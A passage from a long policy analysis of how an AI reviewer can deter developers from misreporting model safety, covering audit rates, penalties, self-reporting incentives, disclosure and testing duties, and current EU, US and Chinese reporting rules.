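| Never check | 100 | 10.5% | 10.5 |
| Decide report by report | 45 | 5% | 5 |
| Commit to checking every report | 0 | 0% | 4 |
| Commit to just above 31.25% | 0 | 0% | 1.25 |

The commitment is hard to keep. When it works, developers report truthfully, so every check costs 4 and finds nothing, and a reviewer with a backlog will be tempted to skip a few. If developers expect this, they start to lie again. *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (Jaag, 2026) derives a similar minimum audit rate for a regulator that relies on private reports, and says that truthful reporting doesn't follow unless the regulator can commit to the audits and enforce the fines. The paper assumes that audits are always accurate. With perfect checks, the rate in the example would fall to 25%.

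*Audit the Auditors* (2026) compares the two situations in a model of a stakeholder who can verify an auditor's work. When the stakeholder decides afterwards how much to verify, stronger incentives for the auditor lead the stakeholder to verify less, as in the inspection game. When the stakeholder commits beforehand, stronger incentives lead it to verify more, because each extra bit of verification draws more effort from the auditor. In the example, by contrast, there is no benefit in checking more than is needed to stop lying. But in both models, the checker can take advantage of strong penalties only by committing beforehand.

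A reviewer could make its commitment believable by publishing how often it checks, choosing reports by lot in front of witnesses, and paying for a fixed number of checks at the start of the year, so that skipping one saves much less. A legislature can also fix the frequency. India's data protection rules require an independent audit of the most significant data-holding companies every year, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

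Committing to an audit rate can't deter lying if the penalty is trivial. If a developer caught lying loses only 0.1, the audit rate needed to deter it is 20/(0.8 × 20.1), or an impossible 124%. Even if the reviewer checks every report, a liar has a 20% chance of gaining 20 and an 80% chance of losing 0.1, so it gains about 3.9 on average. All 100 developers with unsafe models lie, the reviewer checks every report, and 20 unsafe models still get through. The penalty would have to be at least 5 for any audit rate to deter lying.

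A penalty of 0.1 against a gain of 20 is like a $10 million fine on a launch worth $2 billion. A fine capped at a fixed sum may therefore deter a small company but not a large one. Some regulators avoid this by making the fine a multiple of the gain. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* cites China's export control authority, which fines companies five to ten times their turnover from an unlicensed export. If the penalty in the example were five times the developer's gain, the necessary audit rate would be about 21%, or about 11% at ten times, however valuable the launch. The penalty includes everything the developer expects to lose, which may mean delays, lost customers and lawsuits as well as fines.

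### When the reviewer can't check enough

A reviewer may know the right audit rate but lack the staff to reach it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of an auditor who can inspect only 8 of a company's 20 controls (the procedures that keep it within the rules) and finds 80% of the faults in those. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit (8/20 × 0.8) and a 69% chance over three yearly audits.

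A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter the developer in the worked example, who stops lying once that chance passes 25%. Inspecting only 6 controls would not be quite enough, because it gives a 24% chance. The figure for three years is less useful in a pre-deployment review, because an unsafe model could cause harm before the second audit.

The book concludes that better detection or better-chosen targets would help, rather than more auditors. The formula alone doesn't support this, since inspecting 10% more controls raises the chance of discovery as much as finding 10% more of the faults in each. The argument depends on cost, and assumes that automated checks can improve detection almost for free. That may be true of data records, but detecting a dangerous capability in a new model often takes skilled people and a lot of computing.

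Limited capacity also affects what developers learn. In Lukyanov's model, a firm deals repeatedly with an inspector whose capacity it doesn't know. A constrained inspector audits at a low fixed rate, while a functioning one can audit more often by trying harder but still misses some audits. Each missed audit makes the firm think it more likely that the inspector is constrained.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 25% chance that the reviewer can check only 10% of reports and a 75% chance that it can check 50%. The developer then puts its chance of being checked at 40%, above the 31.25% needed to keep it honest. If its next report goes unchecked, it lowers that estimate to 35%. After a second unchecked report, the estimate falls to 29%, and lying on the next release looks profitable. This can happen even when the reviewer can check half of all reports and is trying to, because a developer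 may go unchecked twice in a row by chance.

Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap. He proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to one under certain conditions, but not that such a run will occur. The run may have to be very long if the firm cares a lot about future profits, since in his model getting caught ends the relationship that would have brought them.

An audit that finds nothing has the opposite effect, and in the example, one at the start would raise the developer's estimate from 40% to 47.5%. A reviewer should therefore make sure developers know about its clean checks as well as the problems it finds. Lukyanov also finds that, among inspectors with the same average audit rate at the start, one with a higher minimum rate keeps firms' expectations higher through a run of missed audits. This gives an AI reviewer with an uncertain budget a reason to guarantee a modest number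 of checks every year rather than do many in some years and none in others.

### Rewarding confession and a good record

The reviewer can also reduce the number of checks by getting violators to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose setting the penalty for those who confess equal to the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. Violators then have no reason to hide, and the authority doesn't need to investigate those who confess. Anyone considering a violation faces the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence doesn't change.

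In the example, suppose the reviewer also checks models after release, with the same 25% chance of catching a false report. A developer it catches gives up its gain of 20 and pays 60 on top, so getting caught costs 80 and staying silent costs 20 on average. The reviewer should therefore charge 20 for a confession, or very slightly less. If it charged only 25% of the 60, which is 15, a developer could lie, release the model, confess and keep a profit of 5.

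Developers who don't report their own violations must still face the threat of a check. Kaplow and Shavell show that in their basic model with self-reporting, some enforcement is always worthwhile, whereas without self-reporting the best policy may be no enforcement if investigations are expensive enough.

Regulators can also save checks by directing them at developers with bad records. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) describes the standard model of this, which the economist Winston Harrington published in 1988. The regulator puts firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely, and a target group, which it inspects more often. A firm caught breaking the rules goes into the target group, and one that passes an inspection there has some chance of returning to the good group. This can produce more compliance than inspecting all firms equally, because firms in the target group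 comply to get out of it.

The worked example shows how this happens and why it could be dangerous for AI. Each year, a firm can gain 20 by violating the rules, but it faces a penalty of 60 if caught. Inspections find 80% of violations. The regulator inspects 10% of firms in the good group and 25% of those in the target group, and a clean inspection always returns a firm to the good group. A firm that considered only the current year would violate in either group, because both rates are below the 31.25% needed to deter it. But a firm that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's does best to comply while in the target group and violate while in the good group. Over time, it complies in about 24% of years and is inspected at an average rate of under 14%. If the regulator inspected every firm at that average rate, the firm would never comply.

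This is an improvement for a river, since total pollution falls, but it is much less attractive for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the violators are the firms with good reputations and the fewest inspections. A reviewer can check developers more often if it has caught them before, but it should still check everyone else often enough to deter lying.

Evidence on whether firms behave this way is mixed. Harrington was trying to explain why many firms obeyed environmental rules when regulators seldom pursued violators and penalties were small. *Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that Harrington's result may not hold unless all firms are identical and have known costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance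 and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the two-group system on participants in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

### What American companies confessed to

The United States has tested these ideas in environmental law since 1995, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. To qualify, the EPA says, a company must find the violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it and prevent it from happening again. The agency can waive the entire punitive part of the fine, but it still collects whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so companies cannot profit by deliberately breaking a rule and then confessing.

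Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 cases of self-disclosure from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with cases that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-disclosed violations and 17% of those EPA found. The average fine, before any reduction for disclosure, was $5,674 for self-disclosed violations and $17,800 for those in EPA's ordinary administrative cases. Of 600 self-disclosed violations that EPA publicised in one batch, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

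Companies therefore reported mostly paperwork violations, partly because the policy excluded violations that had caused or might cause serious harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest several other reasons. Paperwork violations may be cheaper for companies to find, and companies may have reported minor violations as "red herrings" to distract regulators from major ones.

Another explanation is the structure of the fine. A company does better by confessing if the share of the fine that EPA waives is greater than the company's chance of escaping detection. If regulators would catch the violation 25% of the time, EPA must waive more than 75% of the fine. If they would catch it 3% of the time, EPA must waive more than 97%. EPA waives only the punitive part, so a waiver that large is possible only for violations that saved the company almost nothing. In GTE's case, the punitive part was 98% of the total.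 A company that had saved millions by not installing pollution controls would still have to pay those millions, so it had much less reason to come forward.

The data don't show which explanation is right. They also don't refute Kaplow and Shavell's theory, because EPA didn't set its discount the way the theory recommends. But they show that a large number of confessions is poor evidence that companies are confessing to their serious violations. A reviewer of AI models likewise shouldn't treat a long list of minor faults in a system card as good evidence that the developer has disclosed the serious ones.

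### Whether confession bought fewer inspections

Stafford tested the red herring idea by estimating how disclosing a violation in 2001 affected a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002. Her data covered about 631,000 facilities that handled hazardous waste. In 2001, regulators inspected about 3% of them, and 325 facilities disclosed a violation. She accounted for facilities being more likely to disclose when they expect an inspection.

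Disclosure reduced the chance of an inspection by four-fifths on average, and from 1.87% to 0.04% for a representative facility. The reduction in percentage points was largest for facilities with a recorded violation in the previous five years. For a representative facility in that group, the chance fell from 15.33% to almost zero. These estimates come from a statistical model and a few hundred disclosures, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The drop in inspections is consistent with the regulator treating disclosure as a sign of good behaviour.

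Stafford warned that facilities could disclose a small violation, enjoy an "enforcement holiday", and use it to commit more serious violations, though she didn't observe them doing this. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators moved their attention away from companies that disclosed, but thought the companies deserved the relief. Those that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance.

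In an earlier version of the same study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records but none among those with more problematic ones. Stafford found that facilities with poor records received the largest reductions in inspections. If both findings are right, regulators reduced inspections most for the facilities whose disclosures were the least reliable guide to their future conduct. A reviewer of AI models could avoid this mistake by reducing the penalty when a developer reports its own violation, but auditing it as often as before.

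### Where AI doesn't fit the theory

The environmental studies concern hundreds of thousands of facilities, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Stafford thought enforcement holidays mattered little in practice because only 5 in 10,000 facilities disclosed and regulators already ignored most of the others. But if five developers produce nearly all frontier models, a holiday for one of them could exempt a fifth of the field.

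Small numbers of reports also make the probabilities in the rule hard to estimate. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 favourable reports a year and checks them all, with an 80% chance of detecting each unsafe model. If 5% of such reports are false, a rate at which the reviewer could reasonably rely on them, the reviewer has a 44% chance of finding no problems that year. If 10.5% are false, which means every developer with an unsafe model is lying, the chance is still 17%. Finding no problems in one year is therefore only weak evidence of which case is true. However, checking all 20 reports costs 80, less than the loss from one unsafe release.

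A larger possible loss also calls for more checking. In the example, the loss was 100, or 25 times the cost of a check, and the reviewer could rely on reports as long as less than 5% of them were false. That limit falls to 0.5% for a loss of 1,000 and 0.05% for a loss of 10,000. Nobody can currently show that favourable reports about frontier models are that dependable. Under the rule, reviewers should therefore check every report when the risks are most severe, and the harder decision is how thorough each check should be.

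Large losses also weaken the penalties that the theory relies on, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the maximum penalty is at least as large as the harm. They say they make this assumption to rule out cases where the best policy is to examine everyone, and that their main results don't depend on it. An AI model that could cause a catastrophe could be one of those cases.

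In the inspection game, the reviewer checks because it would suffer from a mistake, but an agency may bear little of the loss from an unsafe release. If society loses 10,000 and the agency's officials suffer only embarrassment, which they count as a loss of 100, the agency will check as if the whole loss were 100. A legal duty to check removes some of the agency's discretion.

Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that the people in Kaplow and Shavell's model know about all their violations without having to investigate. This may be the assumption that fits AI worst. A factory may have to monitor thousands of valves to find a leak, but it at least knows what a leak is. An AI developer may run every test it can think of and still miss a dangerous ability. The threat of a penalty can't make the developer report an ability it doesn't know about, and may discourage it from looking.

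If the developers of the 40 unsafe models that got favourable reports at the start all honestly believed their models were safe, committing to an audit rate just above 31.25% keeps the other 60 developers honest but doesn't change what these 40 report. The reviewer's average cost per favourable report is then about 4.6 (1.25 for checks and 3.35 for the unsafe models that get through), compared with 5 without commitment. Commitment therefore saves only about 0.4 per report when most false reports are mistakes, compared with 3.75 when they were all lies.

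What the reviewer does in each check then matters more than how often it checks. Rescoring the transcripts or looking for missing results is a good way to catch a developer that lied, but it won't find a danger that the developer's tests could not detect. If a check repeats those tests and finds only 20% of the unsafe models they missed, it is worth 0.9 in the example, well below its cost. A check that uses different tests and finds 80% of those models is worth 3.6, or 36 for a risk ten times as large. A reviewer can keep developers honest with cheap random checks of their records and save its independent testing for the risks with the largest losses, where it should test every model.

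## How a duty to disclose changes what developers test and say

A duty to disclose requires a developer to report what it knows about a model's dangers, but only a duty to test requires it to find out what they are. A developer that never checked whether its model helps with biological weapons may have fully met a duty to disclose, since it had nothing to report. On its own, a duty to disclose can leave the reviewer knowing less than it would with no duty at all.

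### Why the duty can discourage testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) made this argument in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, about a seller who can test a product before selling it. Suppose again that a model's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the developer wants the reviewer's estimate to be as high as possible. The developer initially knows no more than the reviewer, but it can learn the exact quality by running a test that costs the equivalent of 5 points.

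If there is no duty to disclose and nobody tests, the reviewer rates every model at 50. Any one developer could then test in secret, show a result above 50 and hide a result below it. Its rating would average 62.5, or 57.5 after subtracting the 5-point cost of the test, so developers do test. Once the reviewer realises this, it lowers its rating of silent developers, and unravelling continues until every developer tests and shows its result. Their ratings then average 50, or 45 after the cost of the test.

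Under an enforced duty to disclose any result it has, a developer that tests can no longer hide a bad one, so testing gives it 45 on average. It gets 50 if it doesn't test, because the reviewer knows that it has no result to hide, so no developer tests.

| Rule | What developers do | Developer's average, after costs | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Test and show every result | 45 | Every model's quality |
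| Disclose any result you have | Don't test | 50 | Nothing |
| The same, but the reviewer rates untested models at 30 | Test and report | 45 | Every model's quality |
| Test, and disclose the result | Test and report | 45 | Every model's quality |

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, argue that a duty to disclose helps consumers by making companies share the information they already have. But companies look harder for information when they can keep quiet about bad results, and this effect can be large enough to make voluntary disclosure the better rule.

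Less testing isn't always a loss. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) pointed out that sellers who can hide bad results may test too much, since some tests only help them get a better price. Less testing is still a concern where the risks are severe, because a bad result could stop a dangerous release.

### When the argument fails

The argument depends most on the reviewer treating an untested model as average. In the example, developers test once the reviewer rates untested models below 45. A release threshold can also lead them to test. If the reviewer approves only models with an expected quality of at least 60, an untested model is held back, and testing gives it a 40% chance of release. With a threshold of 40, the reviewer approves an untested model, so testing only adds a 40% chance of being stopped. The duty to disclose therefore does most harm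 where the reviewer presumes a model is safe until shown otherwise.

Buyers can also insist on tests. A bank may refuse to buy a model without evidence that it keeps customers' data private. But few buyers will ask whether a model helps strangers make a pathogen, because the pathogen would mostly harm other people.

Developers also need many tests for engineering. A test of hacking ability also measures programming skill, which developers want to improve and advertise, so they would probably run it under any disclosure rule. A duty to disclose is more likely to discourage trials of whether novices can do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help, because these trials are expensive and have much less commercial use.

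The law can also penalize a company for not knowing its product's risks, either directly through a duty to test or indirectly through strict liability, which makes the company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure makes no difference under strict liability, because the company bears the cost of a dangerous product either way. In their model, the same isn't true under negligence liability.

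Finally, developers usually know more than the argument assumes. Engineers who have used a model for months have a fair idea of which tests would go badly, and those are the tests a developer has most reason to skip. When a test is missing, the reviewer should therefore rate the model as worse than average on that risk. If the developer had no idea how the test would go, the reviewer has no reason to expect a worse than average model, and a reviewer that wants to mark it down anyway to encourage testing has to commit to doing so in advance.

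Developers who are required to test can choose an easy or uninformative test unless the rule also specifies what the test must show.

### When the reviewer can watch the testing

Whitmeyer and Zhang study a persuader that designs its own test, with finer tests costing more. After seeing the result, the persuader can either pay to have it certified or say nothing. It wants only to raise the receiver's estimate and keep its own costs down.

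If the receiver can see how the persuader tested, the persuader gathers no evidence. Honest evidence raises the receiver's estimate in some cases and lowers it in others, but on average leaves it unchanged, so the persuader would pay for tests without expecting to gain from them. If the receiver sees that the persuader ran no tests, it has no reason to suspect a hidden result and keeps its original estimate.

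If the receiver can't see the testing, the persuader can't prove that it hasn't tested. A receiver who believed it hadn't would assume an average result when the persuader stayed silent, which would tempt the persuader to test in secret and show only a good result. The persuader therefore gathers evidence, provided that testing and certification are cheap enough. In this model, being able to see the testing never helps the receiver and sometimes leaves it worse off.

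The receiver can also gain when certification costs something, whereas in Verrecchia's model a higher cost of disclosure leads to less disclosure. If certification is free, unravelling forces the persuader to reveal whatever it finds. It then gains nothing from testing, so it learns nothing and obtains a certificate showing that it knows nothing. A moderate fee gives the persuader a reason to test, because the results help it decide whether certification is worth paying for.

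In their worked example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, learning the exact quality would cost the persuader about 3.3 points. The persuader then gathers evidence only if certification costs between 10 and 40 points. If certification costs 25, it runs a test that shows only whether quality is above or below 50, and pays for a certificate if quality is above 50. The receiver estimates quality at 75 with a certificate and 25 without one, and the standard deviation of its error falls from 29 points to 14. The persuader's payoff after costs averages 35, compared with 50 if the receiver had been watching.

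This pass-or-fail test takes 2.5 points, so finding the exact answer would have taken less than one point more. The persuader still doesn't choose to find it, because finer detail wouldn't raise its average rating. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that this holds however few points testing takes, as long as it takes some. A reviewer that wants to know how close a model came to a limit should therefore ask for the score, since the developer may never measure it unless asked.

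The case against watching developers test is weaker in a pre-deployment review than in Whitmeyer and Zhang's theoretical model. If an untested AI model would fail the review's threshold, its developer has to test it whether or not anyone is watching. Whitmeyer and Zhang also assume that nobody falsifies or hides evidence, and say that watching might be better where people do. Their result is still a reason for caution about asking for a complete list of tests, because a developer that expects the request can run fewer tests. The reviewer can guard against this by naming the tests it requires for approval.

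Revealing an adviser's motives can also discourage the adviser from gathering information. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) describes a seller who discloses selectively to steer buyers towards the products that earn it most. The seller needs information about the products to do this. Once buyers know which sales are most profitable, steering stops working and the seller invests less in learning about quality. This finding applies less directly to AI review, because the reviewer already knows that the developer wants to release its model.

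### What liability does to the wording

A company that could face heavy penalties for a false statement has a reason to be accurate but also to be vague, since "we consider the cyber risk manageable" is much harder to prove false than a test score. The buyers in Grossman's model would assume the worst if a company were vague, but the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many readers wouldn't.

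In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss how developers could comply with rules on describing their training data while revealing little. A developer could list thousands of sources without saying which ones matter, or use a phrase such as "publicly available online content". Companies can also disclose too much. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise protect itself in court by warning of every imaginable risk, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the warnings.

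Frank disclosure can also expose a developer to lawsuits over the conduct it discloses. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books invites a copyright claim. Shen and colleagues argue that it may rationally prefer to break California's training-data disclosure rule, which carries a penalty of at most $2,500 per violation. Safety reports create a similar risk. If a report records a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, lawyers for anyone harmed will want to use the report as evidence.

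A reviewer can reduce vagueness by specifying the format of the answer. If the reviewer requires scores, a developer can't just answer "manageable". But this doesn't reduce developers' fear of lawsuits, and more precise answers may even increase it.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The United States can penalise misleading statements about AI safety under ordinary consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive conduct, including misleading users. On 30 September 2026, it disclosed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public.

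Two weeks later, the agency sent each company a document demand of more than 50 pages. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency was gathering information on possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The FTC could use the marketing and incident records to compare what the companies told the public with what they knew.

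On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), which also notes that an investigation is not an accusation of breaking the law.

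It is too early to know how the inquiry will affect disclosure. It gives developers a reason to check their public claims against their own records before publishing. But a developer that publishes detailed assurances has more claims to defend than one that publishes little, although leaving out something important can also be deceptive. Infobae reports that the inquiry also covers METR, which both companies used to analyse incidents. A developer might now hesitate to commission an outside investigation if a law enforcement agency could obtain the findings.

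Deception law is also an uncertain substitute for a duty to report to a reviewer, because it mainly covers statements that mislead customers. On 14 October, for example, several states sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The law would be harder to apply to a misleading figure, deep in a system card, on a danger that no customer was thinking about.

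### What AI developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an annual survey, is the broadest measurement. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and collected the information themselves for six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI.

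The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the survey's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing, and how people use their models and what effects that use has.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the survey. The researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution about the comparison. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in both editions and all scored lower, by 11 points on average. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon lost 2. Harder indicators could explain some of this, but not cases where a company stopped publishing information.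 AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 may be more useful to a reviewer. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on what was already public, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Much of the improvement therefore came from asking specific questions, even though companies faced no legal penalty for refusing to answer.

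Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' risks, but often give too little detail about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't correct for inflated scores.

The index counts what companies disclose and doesn't measure whether it is true or useful. Shen and colleagues, who include two of the index's creators, say it is unclear what specific benefit each indicator is supposed to bring. A company could gain points for disclosing its water use and organisation chart without telling a reviewer anything about the risk of biological weapons.

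The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a different survey, grades companies on their safety practices. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in July 2026, and that the evaluators said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. Neither index can show what a legal duty would do, since companies answered mostly by choice.

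### What happened when the law required clinical trial results

Medicine has much better evidence on this, because a public register lets researchers count the trials whose sponsors should have reported results and didn't. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of most drug and device trials beyond the earliest phase to register each trial, including the main outcome it will measure, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must usually post the results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome, and can be fined more than $10,000 a day if they don't.

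Compliance with the US law requiring sponsors to report clinical trial results was poor at first. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson and colleagues, 2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and were probably covered by the law. Sponsors had reported 13% of them within a year. A clearer rule took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) then followed 4,209 trials that were due to report, and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The rate had stopped improving by mid-2018, and regulators had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a few large companies build most frontier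 models.

Selective reporting seems to have fallen, at least in some fields. Zou and colleagues (2018) compared trials of newly approved psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the 2007 law. The share with results on the register rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, trials with positive results were about one and a half times as likely as other trials to appear in a journal. Afterwards, both groups were equally likely to be published there. All the drugs in these trials were approved, so the trials are weak evidence about drugs that companies abandoned.

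Registration may also have changed the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things changed over those years, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But a drop this large is what one would expect if researchers had previously been choosing their main outcome after seeing the data.

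Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared articles on 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans that the researchers had registered or published beforehand. In 58 of the trials, the researchers left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so in the article. These changes could be found because the plans were public, but someone still had to compare the documents.

Drug companies can't respond to the duty by giving up testing, because regulators won't approve a drug without trials. The medical evidence therefore shows how a duty to disclose works when testing is already required. An AI reviewer could copy the most useful part of the medical rules by asking developers to register a safety test before running it, with the planned number of runs and the score that would count as a failure. A developer that then ran the test ten times and reported only the best score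 would be contradicting its own plan.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues identify three mistakes in rules on training data. They base their argument on the wording of the rules and on experience with food and finance. They didn't measure how developers behave.

One problem with disclosure rules has been called the specification gap, meaning that a rule requires information that can't achieve the rule's purpose. For example, people who want to know whether a developer trained a model on their personal data need a way to search the data, but current rules require only general descriptions. Rules for safety reports could easily have the same problem. If a rule only required developers to publish risk evaluations, a developer could comply with a table of scores that omits the version tested, the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on. The transparency index suggests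 that much current reporting has this flaw.

An enforcement gap exists when a law requires more than anyone checks. Federal regulators randomly sampled American food products in 1994 and found that 48% of labels misstated the amounts of vitamins A and C. Yet they obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. Training data is even harder to check, because nobody can tell from a finished model whether the people in its data gave consent.

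This applies only partly to safety reports. A reviewer with access to the model can rerun a hacking test and compare the scores, but no one can check a claim about consent that way. Claims about the developer's own conduct, such as how many tests it abandoned, are still as hard to verify as claims about training data. A rule with small fines and few inspectors will also be weak, whatever it covers.

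The impact gap arises when accurate information changes nothing. Shen and colleagues argue that consumers can't absorb detailed disclosures, and that they may have no alternative if every developer trains on most of the internet. Pre-deployment review can avoid both problems because the reviewer is an expert and doesn't need an alternative product. But the reviewer does need the power to delay a release, or at least to make the developer answer its questions. The proposal to make CAISI's evaluations mandatory wouldn't give CAISI the power to block a model, so a developer could fully disclose a serious danger and still release the model on schedule.

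## How current rules divide reporting from checking

A reviewer's power to check a developer's report, and the penalty for a false one, depend on where the developer sells its model. The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, test models itself. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government tests models only when developers agree. In China, companies assess their own AI services, and officials then test the services before launch.

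| | European Union | California | New York, from 2027 | US federal government | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer report? | Its risk assessment, test results and safeguards; serious incidents | Summaries of its risk assessments, including for internal use; safety incidents | The same public summaries as in California; safety incidents | Nothing | A self-assessment of its training data and the service's answers |
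| To whom, and by when? | The AI Office, by release or up to 15 business days later; incidents within 2 to 15 days | The public, by release; a state office within 15 days of an incident and usually every three months on internal use | The public, by release; a new state office within 72 hours of an incident | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release | The internet regulator, before launch |
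| Who may check? | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The attorney general can investigate, but nobody has a new power to test models | The new office and the attorney general enforce the law | Federal testers | Provincial and national officials |
| What triggers a check? | Inadequate information, or a decision to investigate systemic risk | A suspected violation | A suspected violation | The developer's consent | Every filing |
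| What can a false report cost? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No specific penalty | Loss of the filing, and a small fine |

Chinese officials test a service regardless of what its developer has reported. American federal testers don't need to find a problem in the developer's report either, but the developer can refuse testing. California and New York don't provide for routine checks, so the public has to rely on the developer's summaries unless something prompts an investigation. The European AI Office sometimes has to find a developer's information inadequate before it can test a model, but not always.

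### What European developers must report

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. Their developers must keep technical documentation, give it to the AI Office on request and publish a summary of their training data. Further duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's guidance, developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In a separate notice, the Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The AI Office should therefore hear of a frontier model before release, even if it has seen no test results.

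The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) gives the details of the risk report. Most of the relevant developers have signed it. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the text reproduced by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way.

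The Code's central document is the model report, in which the developer explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The report must include all test results relevant to the risks, along with the tasks, the scoring, and the methods the developer used to bring out the model's full abilities. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators. This covers much of the list of tests a reviewer would want, but the developer decides which results are relevant, and the Code doesn't expressly require the number of runs or any tests the developer abandoned.

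The developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the developer wrongly scored 10 of 100 attempts at hacking tasks, five random transcripts would have a 42% chance of including at least one of the ten. The AI Office can ask for more, and 30 transcripts would raise the chance to 98%. Both figures assume that the developer actually chooses at random.

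Developers must give the AI Office access to the report by the time they release the model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. They can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report must give their reasons for releasing the model but need not include test results, so the Office may not see those results until three weeks after release. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

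After release, the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines its conclusion, such as a serious incident or a large change in what the model can do. The developer must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. After the Hugging Face break-in, the five-day limit would have started only when OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

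### When a developer can skip outside testing

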